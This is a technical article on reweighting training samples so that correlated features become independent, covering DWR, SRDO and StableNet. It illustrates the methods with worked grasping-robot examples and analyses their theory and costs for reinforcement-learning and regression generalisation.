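# Reweighting training samples to remove feature correlations and improve policy generalisation

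## How correlated features mislead a policy

Sample reweighting for decorrelation is a machine-learning technique for training data in which features vary together without being necessarily connected. It gives each training sample a positive weight that multiplies the sample's contribution to the training loss. With suitable weights, the features become statistically independent in the weighted data, and a model fitted to that data is less likely to use one feature in place of another. Researchers applied the technique to linear regression, then to deep networks for image recognition, and more recently to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

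### States, policies and environments

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the program, usually called an agent, receives a state. For a robot arm this may be a list of joint angles and object positions, or simply a camera image. The agent then takes an action, such as a torque on each joint, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. A policy is the function that maps a state to an action or to a distribution over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards

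$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For a long time researchers tested a policy in the same environment in which they had trained it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover the harder setting in which the two environments differ. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in the test environments. A task in this setting is a collection of environments, and a set of parameters, fixed during each run, determines which one the agent faces. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models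 for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies the same scheme to physical settings, where gravity or friction varies between environments, the reward function stays fixed, and the test environments have their own distribution.

A policy can fail to generalise because of correlations that happened to be in its training data. *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun et al., 2023), which introduced the reweighting method SGFD, gives the example of a robot that grasps objects. If the heavier objects more often lie lower, the robot may learn to set its grip force by height. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe et al., 2023) describes a driving agent trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars, a link that does not hold on real roads. Some such correlations come from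 small or narrow datasets. Others arise because the agent's actions determine which states it visits. For example, as training succeeds, the agent's position becomes correlated with the position of its goal, and more data of the same kind would not remove this correlation.

### Changes to ignore and changes to adapt to

Huang and colleagues use "changed feature" for a feature whose value differs between environments, and they divide changed features into task-irrelevant and task-relevant ones. A video playing behind a simulated walking robot is task-irrelevant because the best action is the same whatever the video shows. The length of the robot's limbs and the mass of an object it has to lift are task-relevant because the best action depends on them.

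The changes that matter are not always obvious in advance. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent under default settings to swing up a pendulum, a task the field had regarded as solved for years. They then varied one setting at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its usual value. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length or its maximum speed hurt performance badly, while changing the limits on the starting angle and starting speed did not hurt it.

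Much of the earlier work on visual tasks aimed at invariance. An encoder, the part of the network that compresses an image into a short vector, learns to leave out whatever varies between environments, and the policy receives only what remains. This suits varying video backgrounds, but removing limb length can make the policy fail. Two robots in the same pose, one with short legs and one with long, need different torques to stay upright. If the encoder maps both images to the same vector, the policy applies the same torque to both robots, which is wrong for at least one of them.

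Benjamins and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no single policy is optimal in both of two environments, then at least one state reachable in both has different best actions in each, and a policy that receives only the state can output only one of them. An optimal policy for the whole collection is therefore guaranteed to exist only if the policy also receives the setting that distinguishes the environments. Their smallest example has three states. In one environment, an action leads to a reward of 10. In a second, the same action leads to a different state, worth 1. In a third, it leads to the same state as in the first, but the reward there is 1. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot tell whether the action is good.

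Benjamins and colleagues also measured the loss in performance on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. They trained one agent on 64 pole lengths without access to the length, and a separate specialist on each length. The general agent finished around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. An invariant encoder receives the length but discards it, so its policy lacks the same information. Under the theorem, one policy can in principle act well in every setting if the observation already reveals the setting, as a camera image of a robot reveals its limbs. The researchers doubt that this happens reliably. In their tests, explicit access to the setting clearly improved a simulated walker in fluids of varying viscosity but made no meaningful difference to average performance on the pendulum.

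Correlated features can mislead a policy even when the feature that changes is irrelevant to the task. Suppose an object's colour is correlated with its size during training, and only size affects the best action. Dunion and colleagues point out that a method which requires independent features in the encoder's output cannot separate colour from size, since each carries information about the other, and so it encodes both in a single feature. A familiar size in an unfamiliar colour then changes that feature, and the policy chooses the wrong action for a size it had already learned to handle. They add that methods that train for invariance to backgrounds do not account for such correlations either. Reweighting instead leaves both features in the data and changes how often they occur together.

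### A worked example

Take 100 states from the grasping task, with each object either heavy or light and either low or high.

| Object | States | Weight | States × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, low | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Heavy, high | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Light, low | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Light, high | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |

Let $m$ be $+1$ for heavy and $-1$ for light, and let $h$ be $+1$ for low and $-1$ for high. Both features average zero and have variance 1, so their correlation is the average of the product $mh$, which is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6.

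Suppose the right grip depends only on mass, firm for heavy objects and gentle for light ones. A policy that uses only height, gripping low objects firmly and high ones gently, is right in 80 of the 100 states. In a warehouse where most of the heavy objects are on the top shelf, so that the counts of 40 and 10 are swapped, the same policy is right in only 20.

A policy that uses only mass is right every time, and training may eventually find it, but gradient descent first gives weight to height as well. Suppose a linear policy has an output of $b_m m + b_h h$ and a target of $m$, and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error with both coefficients starting at zero. The first step moves $b_m$ in proportion to the average of $m \cdot m$, which is 1, and $b_h$ in proportion to the average of $h \cdot m$, which is 0.6. The output for a heavy object is then four times as large when the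 object is low as when it is high. Later steps shrink the height coefficient, and with enough of them it vanishes, because mass alone determines the target. Some of it remains if training stops early or penalises large coefficients.

The weights in the table come from a formula that Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, put to use for regression and that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, write out in full:

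$$w(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \frac{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_d)}{P(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_d)}.$$

Each state's weight is the probability that its combination of feature values would have if the features were independent, divided by the probability it actually has. Half the objects are heavy and half are low, so under independence each of the four combinations would hold a quarter of the states. The two common combinations hold 0.4 of the states each and get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The two rare ones hold 0.1 each and get 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. After weighting, each combination counts as 25 of the 100 states, and the correlation is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

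With these weights, the height-only policy scores 50 out of 100, no better than chance. In the linear policy, every gradient step leaves the height coefficient at zero. The slides for *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* show a smaller case, with cat images whose content is correlated with the background. The weights there are 2/3 and 2, so each group counts as two images. The formula gives these values when each common combination has three images and each rare one has one.

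Other weights would also make the two features independent, as long as heavy-low times light-high equals heavy-high times light-low in the weighted counts. For example, the counts could be 36, 24, 24 and 16, in the order of the table. The formula also preserves each feature's own distribution, so half the weighted objects are still heavy and half are still low. Zero correlation is equivalent to independence in this example because each feature has only two values, but the two are not equivalent in general.

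### Reweighting and resampling

Instead of multiplying losses, one can draw states in proportion to their weights. Each state in a common cell then has a probability of 0.625/100 on every draw and each state in a rare cell 2.5/100, so 100 draws with replacement contain on average 25 states from every cell. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on state $i$, the expected gradient is the same under both schemes:

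$$\sum_i \frac{1}{100}\,(w_i\, g_i) \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{100}\; g_i .$$

The left side samples uniformly and multiplies each gradient by its weight, while the right side uses the weights to set the sampling probabilities. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove the corresponding result for the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which many reinforcement-learning algorithms take their training batches.

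Reweighting and resampling give the same average gradient, but reweighting gives a noisier one because a reweighted batch contains few rare states, each with a large multiplier. If all 100 gradients in the example had the same length, the mean square of a single reweighted gradient would be 1.56 times that of a resampled one. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) demonstrates the effect using a loss with two minima and data in which a group that should have a 60% share had only 10%. Training with reweighting started close to the better minimum but moved to the worse one within a few steps, while training with resampling stayed close to the better minimum despite starting further from it.

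That case is deliberately harsh, with a largest weight of 6 and a high learning rate. Fujimoto and colleagues found on a standard benchmark that they could replace non-uniform sampling with uniform sampling and an adjusted loss without affecting performance. So the choice between resampling and adjusting the loss seems to matter mainly when the weights are very uneven. Resampling also adds no new information. It shows the same ten heavy, high objects two and a half times as often, and by the usual measure these weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 states to 64.

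### When no weights exist

If the rare cells are empty, so that the data holds only 50 heavy, low objects and 50 light, high ones, the formula divides 0.25 by zero. No other choice of weights helps. Let $q$ be the weighted share of heavy, low objects. Because every heavy object is low and every low object is heavy, heavy objects and low objects each also have share $q$. Independence requires the share of heavy, low objects to equal the product of these two shares, so $q = q^2$, which holds only if $q$ is 0 or 1. Either value gives half the data a weight of zero. Neither feature then varies in the remaining data, so the policy can't learn the effect of either one.

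If even one combination of feature values is missing from the data, reweighting cannot make the features independent, because one of the two products in the independence condition is zero and the other is not. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that every combination has positive probability. For example, a robot whose training data includes no heavy objects on high shelves needs new samples of that combination, because reweighting cannot create them.

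### Decorrelating features is not balancing labels

A more familiar use of weights is to balance the classes in a dataset. If 90% of the examples have one label, the examples with the rare label get larger weights. In the grasping data, fifty states require a firm grip and fifty a gentle one, so class balancing would give every state a weight of 1 and leave the correlation between mass and height at 0.6.

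A different kind of balancing makes a feature independent of the label, which for a policy is the action. In this example, doing this for height would give the same weights as before, because the right grip is a function of mass. Doing it for mass would weaken the relation between mass and grip, which the policy has to learn. If the task also includes reaching, the changed feature, height, becomes relevant to the task, because the arm must go down for low objects. Making height independent of the arm's movement would then remove a true association, whereas making it independent of mass would leave that association intact.

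The method analysed by Xu and colleagues computes its weights from the input features $X$ alone, without using the outcome $Y$. Multiplying the joint distribution by $w(X)$ therefore changes how often each combination of features occurs, but not the distribution of outcomes for a given combination. This matches covariate shift, the kind of change the method is meant for, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of output to input stays fixed. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) describes an iterative variant that needs $Y$ to learn its weights, and lists this as a drawback, along with the time the iterations take.

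## How the sample weights are computed

The formula applied to the grasping data requires the probability of every combination of feature values. Two binary features have only four combinations, so counting samples is enough to estimate their probabilities. Ten features with ten values each have ten billion combinations, nearly all of which are absent from any dataset of realistic size. A continuous feature, such as a joint angle, rarely takes exactly the same value twice. Practical methods therefore learn the weights by optimisation.

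### Covariate balancing

The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers estimate a treatment's effect from data in which the treatment wasn't randomly assigned. Suppose older patients take a drug more often than younger ones. Comparing recovery rates with and without the drug then mixes the drug's effect with the effect of age. Covariate balancing weights each patient so that age and the other background variables (the covariates) have the same distribution in both groups. Any remaining difference in recovery can't come from those variables.

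In the grasping data, mass can serve as the treatment and height as the covariate. Of the heavy objects, 80% are at a low height, compared with 20% of the light ones. The weights from the worked example bring both figures to 50%.

Causal studies usually have one treatment, which the researcher picks in advance. A prediction model has many features, and nobody knows beforehand which matter. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) therefore treat each feature in turn as the treatment and balance all the others against it. Earlier methods of this kind handled only binary features and outcomes. A continuous feature doesn't divide the data into two groups, so Kuang and colleagues require its weighted covariance with every other feature to be zero.

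### Decorrelated weighting regression

Their method, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), starts from a condition for independence. Two features $X_j$ and $X_k$ with finitely many values are independent if

$$\mathbb{E}[X_j^a X_k^b] = \mathbb{E}[X_j^a]\,\mathbb{E}[X_k^b]$$

for all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$. No algorithm can enforce infinitely many conditions, so DWR keeps only $a = b = 1$, which says that the covariance is zero. For $n$ samples with $p$ features, where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of sample $i$ and the weights $W_i$ average 1, the loss is

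$$\mathcal{L}_B = \sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i\, x_{ij}x_{ik} - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i\, x_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i\, x_{ik}\Big)\Big)^2 .$$

The expression in the outer brackets is the weighted covariance of features $j$ and $k$. With equal weights it is 0.6 in the grasping data, and the loss is 0.72 because the sum counts the pair twice. Raising the weight of a state in which $m$ and $h$ have the same sign increases the covariance, and raising the weight of any other state decreases it. Each step of gradient descent therefore lowers the weights of the 80 common states and raises those of the 20 rare ones by the same amount. The covariance reaches zero when the common states have a weight of 0.4 and the rare ones 1.6. Dividing these by the average weight, 0.64, gives the earlier values of 0.625 and 2.5.

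Many other sets of weights also bring the loss to zero. Kuang and colleagues narrow the choice with two penalties,

$$\frac{\lambda_3}{n}\sum_i W_i^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_4\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i - 1\Big)^2 .$$

The first discourages very uneven weights. The second stops all the weights from shrinking to zero, which would eliminate every covariance but also discard all the data.

The penalty on uneven weights can change how often each feature value occurs. In the grasping data, weights of 0.625 and 2.5 make mass and height independent, but two other sets do so with the most even weights possible. The first gives heavy, low objects a weight of 1.31, both rare combinations a weight of 2, and light, high objects a weight of 0.19. The second swaps 1.31 and 0.19. Both raise the effective sample size from 64 to 67, but the first puts 72% of the total weight on heavy objects and 72% on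 low ones. Descent from equal weights would not find either set here because the example is perfectly symmetric, but real data rarely is.

Once the weights exist, they can go into an ordinary weighted regression. DWR instead learns both together by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_i W_i\,(Y_i - X_i\beta)^2$$

over the weights $W$ and the coefficients $\beta$, with upper limits on $\mathcal{L}_B$, on the two penalties and on the total size of the coefficients. It starts with every weight at 1 and every coefficient at 0. Each round takes a gradient step on the weights with the coefficients fixed, then a step on the coefficients with the weights fixed, until the loss stops changing. A round costs on the order of $np^2$ operations, since every pair of features needs a sum over all samples.

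In the joint version, the optimiser can reduce the weighted error by lowering the weights of samples that the current model predicts badly. If the model relies on height, these samples are the rare objects that are heavy and high or light and low, whose weights ought to rise. Only the limit on $\mathcal{L}_B$ counteracts this, and only if it is tight enough. Kuang and colleagues chose all the limits by cross-validation, from values between 0.01 and 100. Computing the weights first, from the features alone, avoids the problem.

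Covariance also misses some kinds of dependence. Suppose 100 objects sit on three shelves, coded 1, 0 and −1 from bottom to top. Of the 50 heavy objects, 20 are on the bottom shelf, 10 in the middle and 20 on top. Of the 50 light ones, 10 are on the bottom, 30 in the middle and 10 on top. The covariance between mass and height is zero, so DWR has nothing to correct and leaves every weight at 1. Yet an object on the middle shelf has a 25% chance of being heavy, compared with 67% on the other two shelves. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding powers of the features as further columns. Squared height would reveal the dependence here, since its covariance with mass is 0.2, but the analyst has to choose the right powers, and each new column adds more pairs to decorrelate.

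### Weights from a classifier

Shen and colleagues estimate the ratio of probabilities directly. Their method, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), requires a second dataset in which the features are independent, which it builds from the first. For each new row, it draws the mass from one randomly chosen state, the height from another, and so on. Each column keeps its own distribution but becomes independent of the others.

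SRDO then labels the shuffled rows $Z = 1$ and the real ones $Z = 0$ and trains a classifier to tell them apart. With equally many rows of each kind, Bayes' theorem turns the classifier's output into the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(Z=1\mid x)}{P(Z=0\mid x)} .$$

Dividing all the weights by their average makes the new average 1. In the two-shelf example, about 25 of 100 shuffled rows are heavy and low, compared with 40 of 100 real rows. A well-trained classifier gives a heavy, low object a 25/65 probability of being shuffled, so its weight is 25/40 = 0.625. For a heavy, high object, the probability is 25/35 and the weight is 25/10 = 2.5.

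The classifier must be able to represent the dependence. Logistic regression on mass and height alone would fail even in this simple case. Both datasets have the same average mass and height, so the best such classifier outputs 50% for every row, and all the weights are equal. With the product $mh$ as an extra input, it can reproduce the correct weights exactly, and a small neural network can learn the product by itself. On three shelves, a flexible classifier would give heavy objects a weight of 2 on the middle shelf and 0.75 on the others, and light objects a weight of 0.67 on the middle shelf and 1.5 on the others. SRDO can therefore remove the dependence that covariance does not detect, without the analyst having to think of squared height.

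A classifier is only one way to estimate the ratio. Xu and colleagues also mention least-squares importance fitting, which trains the weighting function itself. If $P$ is the distribution of the real data and $Q$ that of the shuffled data, the loss is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}w(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(x)\big].$$

For a single combination of features, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}P(x)\,w^2 - Q(x)\,w$, which is smallest at $w = Q(x)/P(x)$, the same ratio the classifier estimates. Minimising this loss also minimises the mean squared error of the weights, which Xu and colleagues' error analysis requires to be small.

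The weights need one more correction if the model predicts a class instead of a number. Near its solution, the logistic loss behaves like a squared error in which each sample has an implicit weight of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, where $\tilde p$ is the predicted probability. Shen and colleagues divide the density ratio by this factor so that the features are uncorrelated under the combined weight. A sample predicted with 99% confidence then gets about 25 times the weight of a sample at 50% with the same density ratio. To reduce this variation, Shen and colleagues suggest ignoring samples that an initial model predicts correctly with high confidence.

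### Random Fourier features

DWR and SRDO work on a fixed table of features. With images, the features are the coordinates of the encoder's output, called latent features, and these change with every training step. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adapted reweighting to this setting with a method called StableNet, which needed a test for nonlinear dependence that takes little enough compute to run at every step.

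Two variables $A$ and $B$ are independent exactly when $f(A)$ and $g(B)$ have zero covariance for all bounded functions $f$ and $g$. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) makes this testable by restricting $f$ and $g$ to a family that a kernel defines, a kernel being a function that measures how similar two values are. For some kernels, including the Gaussian one, the family is rich enough for the criterion to be zero only under independence. Its usual estimate from $n$ samples is

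$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde k(A_i,A_j)\,\tilde k(B_i,B_j),$$

where $\tilde k$ is the kernel after subtraction of its averages. The sum is large when samples with similar values of $A$ also tend to have similar values of $B$. It compares every sample with every other, so doubling the batch quadruples the work, and Zhang and colleagues judged this too expensive for deep networks on large datasets.

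Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a handful of random functions. As Gundersen (2019), in *Random Fourier Features*, explains, they come from a 2007 paper by Rahimi and Recht on kernel methods for large datasets. StableNet uses functions of the form

$$u(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega x + \phi),$$

with the frequency $\omega$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the phase $\phi$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. These cosines are useful because of their average product. For two values $x$ and $y$, the identity for a product of cosines gives

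$$u(x)\,u(y) = \cos\big(\omega(x-y)\big) + \cos\big(\omega(x+y)+2\phi\big).$$

The second term averages to zero over the random phase, and the first averages to the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ over the random frequency. A few cosines are therefore enough to approximate the kernel without any pairwise comparison of samples.

StableNet applies five random cosines to one feature and five to the other, and computes the covariance of each of the 25 pairs. These covariances form a cross-covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_{AB}$. The sum of its squared entries, the squared Frobenius norm, measures the dependence. Replacing the kernels in the HSIC formula with the cosines gives the same sum divided by 25, apart from a small difference in how the covariances are normalised. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of samples. Zhang and colleagues take the number five from earlier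 work on independence tests.

On the three shelves, the function $\sqrt2\cos(h)$ has a covariance of −0.13 with mass, so it detects the dependence that plain height misses. Shifting the cosine by a quarter turn gives a sine, which has opposite values on the top and bottom shelves and zero covariance with mass. The method uses several random functions because a single one can miss a dependence in this way.

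### The StableNet training loop

StableNet seeks the weights that minimise the sum of $\|\hat\Sigma\|_F^2$ over all pairs of latent features. Two difficulties remain. The features change as the encoder learns, and each training step sees only a small batch of images, which gives a poor estimate of how the features vary together in the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues respond by relearning the weights for every batch and by keeping a memory of earlier batches. One training step runs as follows:

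1. The encoder turns the $B$ images of the batch into latent features $\mathbf{Z}_L$.
2. The program appends $k$ saved groups of features and their weights, each as large as a batch, for a total of $(k+1)B$ rows.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the batch's own weights $\mathbf{w}_L$ to reduce the dependence across all these rows. The saved weights stay fixed.
4. The program multiplies each image's classification loss by its weight and updates the encoder and the classifier.
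5. Each saved group moves towards the current batch:

$$\mathbf{Z}_{Gi} \leftarrow \alpha_i \mathbf{Z}_{Gi} + (1-\alpha_i)\mathbf{Z}_L, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{Gi} \leftarrow \alpha_i \mathbf{w}_{Gi} + (1-\alpha_i)\mathbf{w}_L .$$

A group with $\alpha_i$ near 1 changes slowly and serves as long-term memory, while one with a small $\alpha_i$ follows recent batches. Storage depends on $kB$ rather than the size of the dataset. After training, the network classifies new images without computing any sample weights.

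Step 5 gives the memory a weakness. Each saved row is a running average over unrelated images that occupied the same row in successive batches, rather than the feature vector of a single image. If the encoder stays fixed and the images are independent draws, these averages keep the linear correlations of single images. Nonlinear dependence fades, because averages of many independent draws approach a joint normal distribution, in which uncorrelated variables are independent. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the variance of the averages is also only about a twentieth of that of a single image, and most cosines are nearly linear over so narrow a range. The slow groups therefore mainly carry information about linear correlation, and evidence of nonlinear dependence has to come from the current batch and the fast groups.

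### The squared weight in StableNet's formula

Zhang and colleagues print the weighted cross-covariance matrix as

$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;\mathbf{w}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\Big(w_i\mathbf{u}(A_i)-\frac1n\sum_j w_j\mathbf{u}(A_j)\Big)^{\!T}\Big(w_i\mathbf{v}(B_i)-\frac1n\sum_j w_j\mathbf{v}(B_j)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the two sets of cosines. The weight multiplies both factors, so every product $\mathbf{u}(A_i)^T\mathbf{v}(B_i)$ has the coefficient $w_i^2$. In a weighted covariance, as in the DWR loss, it has the coefficient $w_i$.

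On the grasping data, the printed formula and the true weighted covariance lead to different weights. Suppose mass and height themselves replace the cosines, and each of the 80 common states has weight $a$ and each of the 20 rare ones has weight $b$. Both weighted means are zero by symmetry, and an average weight of 1 requires $80a + 20b = 100$. The printed formula is zero when $80a^2 = 20b^2$, so $a = 5/6$ and $b = 5/3$. The true weighted covariance is zero when $80a = 20b$, so $a = 0.625$ and $b = 2.5$.

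| Weights (common, rare) | Printed formula | True correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 5/6, 5/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.625, 2.5 | −0.95 | 0 |

Minimising the printed quantity thus removes less than half of the correlation, and a policy that uses only height would still be right in two thirds of the weighted states. The printed formula gives a larger dependence with the weights that make mass and height independent than with no weighting. Minimising it removes a smaller share of stronger correlations. In a table with the same symmetry and an initial correlation of 0.9, weights that bring the printed quantity to zero would leave a correlation of 0.63.

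The cosines of mass and height add a second distortion because their averages are generally not zero. A nonzero average acts like a constant added to the feature. Adding a constant does not change how a feature depends on anything else, and a true covariance does not change either, but the result of the printed formula does, because the formula multiplies the constant by the uneven weights. Averaged over all random frequencies and phases, the printed loss for the grasping data is lowest at weights of about 0.85 for the common states and 1.62 for the rare ones. These weights leave a correlation of 0.35.

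The square is probably a slip in the paper. Zhang and colleagues present their weighting as an extension of DWR, and Xu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on StableNet, describe it as DWR combined with random Fourier features. The appendix of the StableNet paper contains another slip, a $\mathbf{Z}$ where the update of the saved weights should have a $\mathbf{w}$. The published accuracy figures come from the code, so the square affects them only if the code contains it too, and the printed equation can't settle that. A new implementation should subtract the weighted means first and apply the weight once:

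$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;\mathbf{w}} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big(\mathbf{u}(A_i)-\bar{\mathbf{u}}_w\big)^T\big(\mathbf{v}(B_i)-\bar{\mathbf{v}}_w\big), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{u}}_w = \frac1n\sum_j w_j\mathbf{u}(A_j),$$

with $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_w$ defined in the same way.

### Detection and cost

| Method | Dependence it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| DWR | Covariance between pairs of features | About $np^2$ operations per round |
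| SRDO | Any dependence the classifier can represent, including among three or more features | Training a classifier on real and shuffled rows |
| StableNet | Linear and nonlinear dependence between pairs | 25 covariances per pair of features, at every weight update in every batch |

DWR and StableNet examine features two at a time, so they can guarantee only pairwise independence, even when they work perfectly. Suppose three features each take the value 1 or -1. The first two are independent, and the third equals their product in 80% of states, with all combinations otherwise equally common. Every pair is then independent, so both methods would leave the weights equal, but a neural network can still predict the third feature from the other two. The density-ratio formula gives a weight of 0.625 to states where the product rule holds and 2.5 to the others. SRDO can find these weights if its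 classifier can represent a product of three features.

This wider reach requires more data. As the number of features grows, the samples cover the feature space more thinly, which makes the ratio harder for the classifier to estimate. Removing covariances is easier, but *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) notes that DWR struggles to bring its loss close to zero unless the samples far outnumber the features. It also notes that both methods lose too much effective sample size when the relevant features are strongly correlated among themselves, because they remove those correlations along with the harmful ones. This reduction in sample size compounds quickly as correlated pairs are added. For ten mutually independent pairs of features, each as correlated as mass and height, the density-ratio weights would have a mean square of $1.5625^{10}$, or about 87, so ten thousand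 samples would have an effective sample size of about 115.

StableNet's computation comes mostly from comparing pairs of features. A vector of 512 latent features has 130,816 pairs, each with 25 covariances, so one evaluation of the loss involves about 3.3 million covariances. Zhang and colleagues reduce this number by measuring dependence among a random subset of the features. The repeated weight updates also add settings for the user to choose, such as their learning rate, 3.0 by default. In the code repository, *StableNet*, the developers warn that some settings need careful tuning and that their effect can vary with the task, the hardware and even the random seed.

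The methods also differ in how they handle new data, which arrives throughout reinforcement learning. DWR learns one weight per sample, so a new state has no weight until the optimisation runs again. SRDO uses a classifier to compute weights from the features, so it can weight a new state immediately, but the classifier's estimates go out of date as the agent starts to visit different states. StableNet computes new weights for every batch and is the only one of the three designed for features that change during training.

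## What has been proved, and what regression experiments show

Xu and colleagues analyse the case where the weights are perfect, so that all features are independent in the weighted data. They prove what a linear regression on that data learns, even if the outcome depends nonlinearly on the features. Their analysis starts by defining the features that a model should use.

### The minimal stable variable set

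Let $X$ stand for all the features together and $Y$ for the outcome, such as the right grip force. A subset $S$ of the features is a stable variable set if it predicts the average outcome as well as the full set does:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X].$$

In the grasping example, mass alone is a stable set, and so are mass and height together. A stable set is minimal if the equation would no longer hold after removing any feature, so the minimal set here is mass alone.

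There is exactly one minimal set if every combination of feature values has positive probability. Suppose that mass and colour form a stable set, and that mass and height form another. The first set leaves out height, so changing only the height does not change the expected grip. The same is true of colour, which the second set leaves out. Since every combination of colour and height occurs at each mass, mass alone must determine the expected grip. The argument fails when combinations are missing. If every heavy object is low and every light one is high, mass and height each predict the grip perfectly, and each is a minimal set.

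Xu and colleagues show that a set of features allows the best possible predictions in a new environment if and only if the set is stable in the training data. They assume that the outcome has the same relation to the features in the new environment as in the training data, and that the features have the same support, meaning the same combinations of values occur with positive probability.

Whether the relation stays the same depends on which features the dataset contains. If the dataset records height but not mass, height is the minimal stable set, because it is the only recorded feature that predicts the grip. In a warehouse with most of the heavy objects on the top shelf, the relation between grip and height reverses, and the guarantee no longer applies. A policy that cannot observe a robot's limb length has the same problem.

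The definition also considers only the outcome's mean, so the set excludes any feature that affects the outcome's spread but not its mean. This suits squared error and two-class cross-entropy, because predicting the conditional mean minimises both losses. Xu and colleagues leave classification with more than two classes to future work, so their theorems do not cover a policy that chooses among more than two discrete actions.

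### Why the other coefficients are zero

If data are unlimited and the weights make all features mutually independent, weighted least squares gives a coefficient of zero to every feature outside the minimal stable set. To prove this, let $X_i$ be such a feature and $X_{-i}$ all the others.

1. The weights depend only on the features, so they leave $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ unchanged.
2. Because $X_i$ is outside the set, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ equals some function $f(X_{-i})$ of the other features.
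3. In the weighted data, $X_i$ is independent of $X_{-i}$, so its covariance with $f(X_{-i})$ is zero. Its covariance with $Y$ is therefore zero too.
4. When the features are uncorrelated, the coefficient of each one is its covariance with $Y$ divided by its variance. For $X_i$ this is zero.

The function $f$ can have any shape, so the result holds for a linear model of a nonlinear relation. Step 3, however, requires $X_i$ to be independent of all the other features jointly, not just of each one separately.

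### Pairwise and mutual independence

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two fair coins with values 1 and −1, and let the outcome be their product, $Y=S_1S_2$. A third feature $V$ equals $Y$ in 90% of the samples and $-Y$ in the rest. The minimal stable set is $S_1$ and $S_2$, since together they determine $Y$ exactly.

Every pair of inputs is independent. Knowing $S_1$ says nothing about the product, and so nothing about $V$, as long as $S_2$ is unknown. The coefficients of an unweighted linear fit are therefore the separate averages

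$$\mathbb{E}[S_1Y]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[S_2Y]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[VY]=0.9-0.1=0.8 .$$

The model predicts $0.8V$ and ignores both features that determine the outcome. Pairwise methods such as DWR would leave the weights equal, so the model would stay the same.

Mutual independence requires each of the eight combinations of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ to have probability 1/8. The four combinations with $V = S_1S_2$ each have probability 0.225, and the other four each have 0.025. The density-ratio formula therefore gives them weights of 0.125/0.225 = 5/9 and 0.125/0.025 = 5, respectively. In the weighted data, $V$ agrees with $Y$ half the time, and the coefficient of $V$ is zero.

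The coefficients of $S_1$ and $S_2$ are still zero, so the weighted model always predicts 0. Its mean squared error is 1 in every environment. The unweighted model has an error of 0.36 in the training environment, but 2.92 in one where $V$ equals $Y$ only 10% of the time. Reweighting stops the model from relying on the spurious correlation, but the linear model still lacks the product term it needs to predict $Y$.

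Xu and colleagues also have a theorem that, for each feature in the minimal set, some decorrelating weights give it a nonzero coefficient. They add that the method may miss a relevant feature whose weighted correlation with the outcome happens to be zero, but call such cases very rare. The product of two coins is a simple example. The paper also requires each feature to average zero under the weights, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ must remain fair coins, and no permitted weights give either one a nonzero coefficient. The theorem holds for this example only if the weights can shift the averages. If $S_2$ averaged 0.5, for instance, a regression with an intercept would give $S_1$ a coefficient of 0.5. The density-ratio formula would not produce such weights, because it preserves each feature's own distribution.

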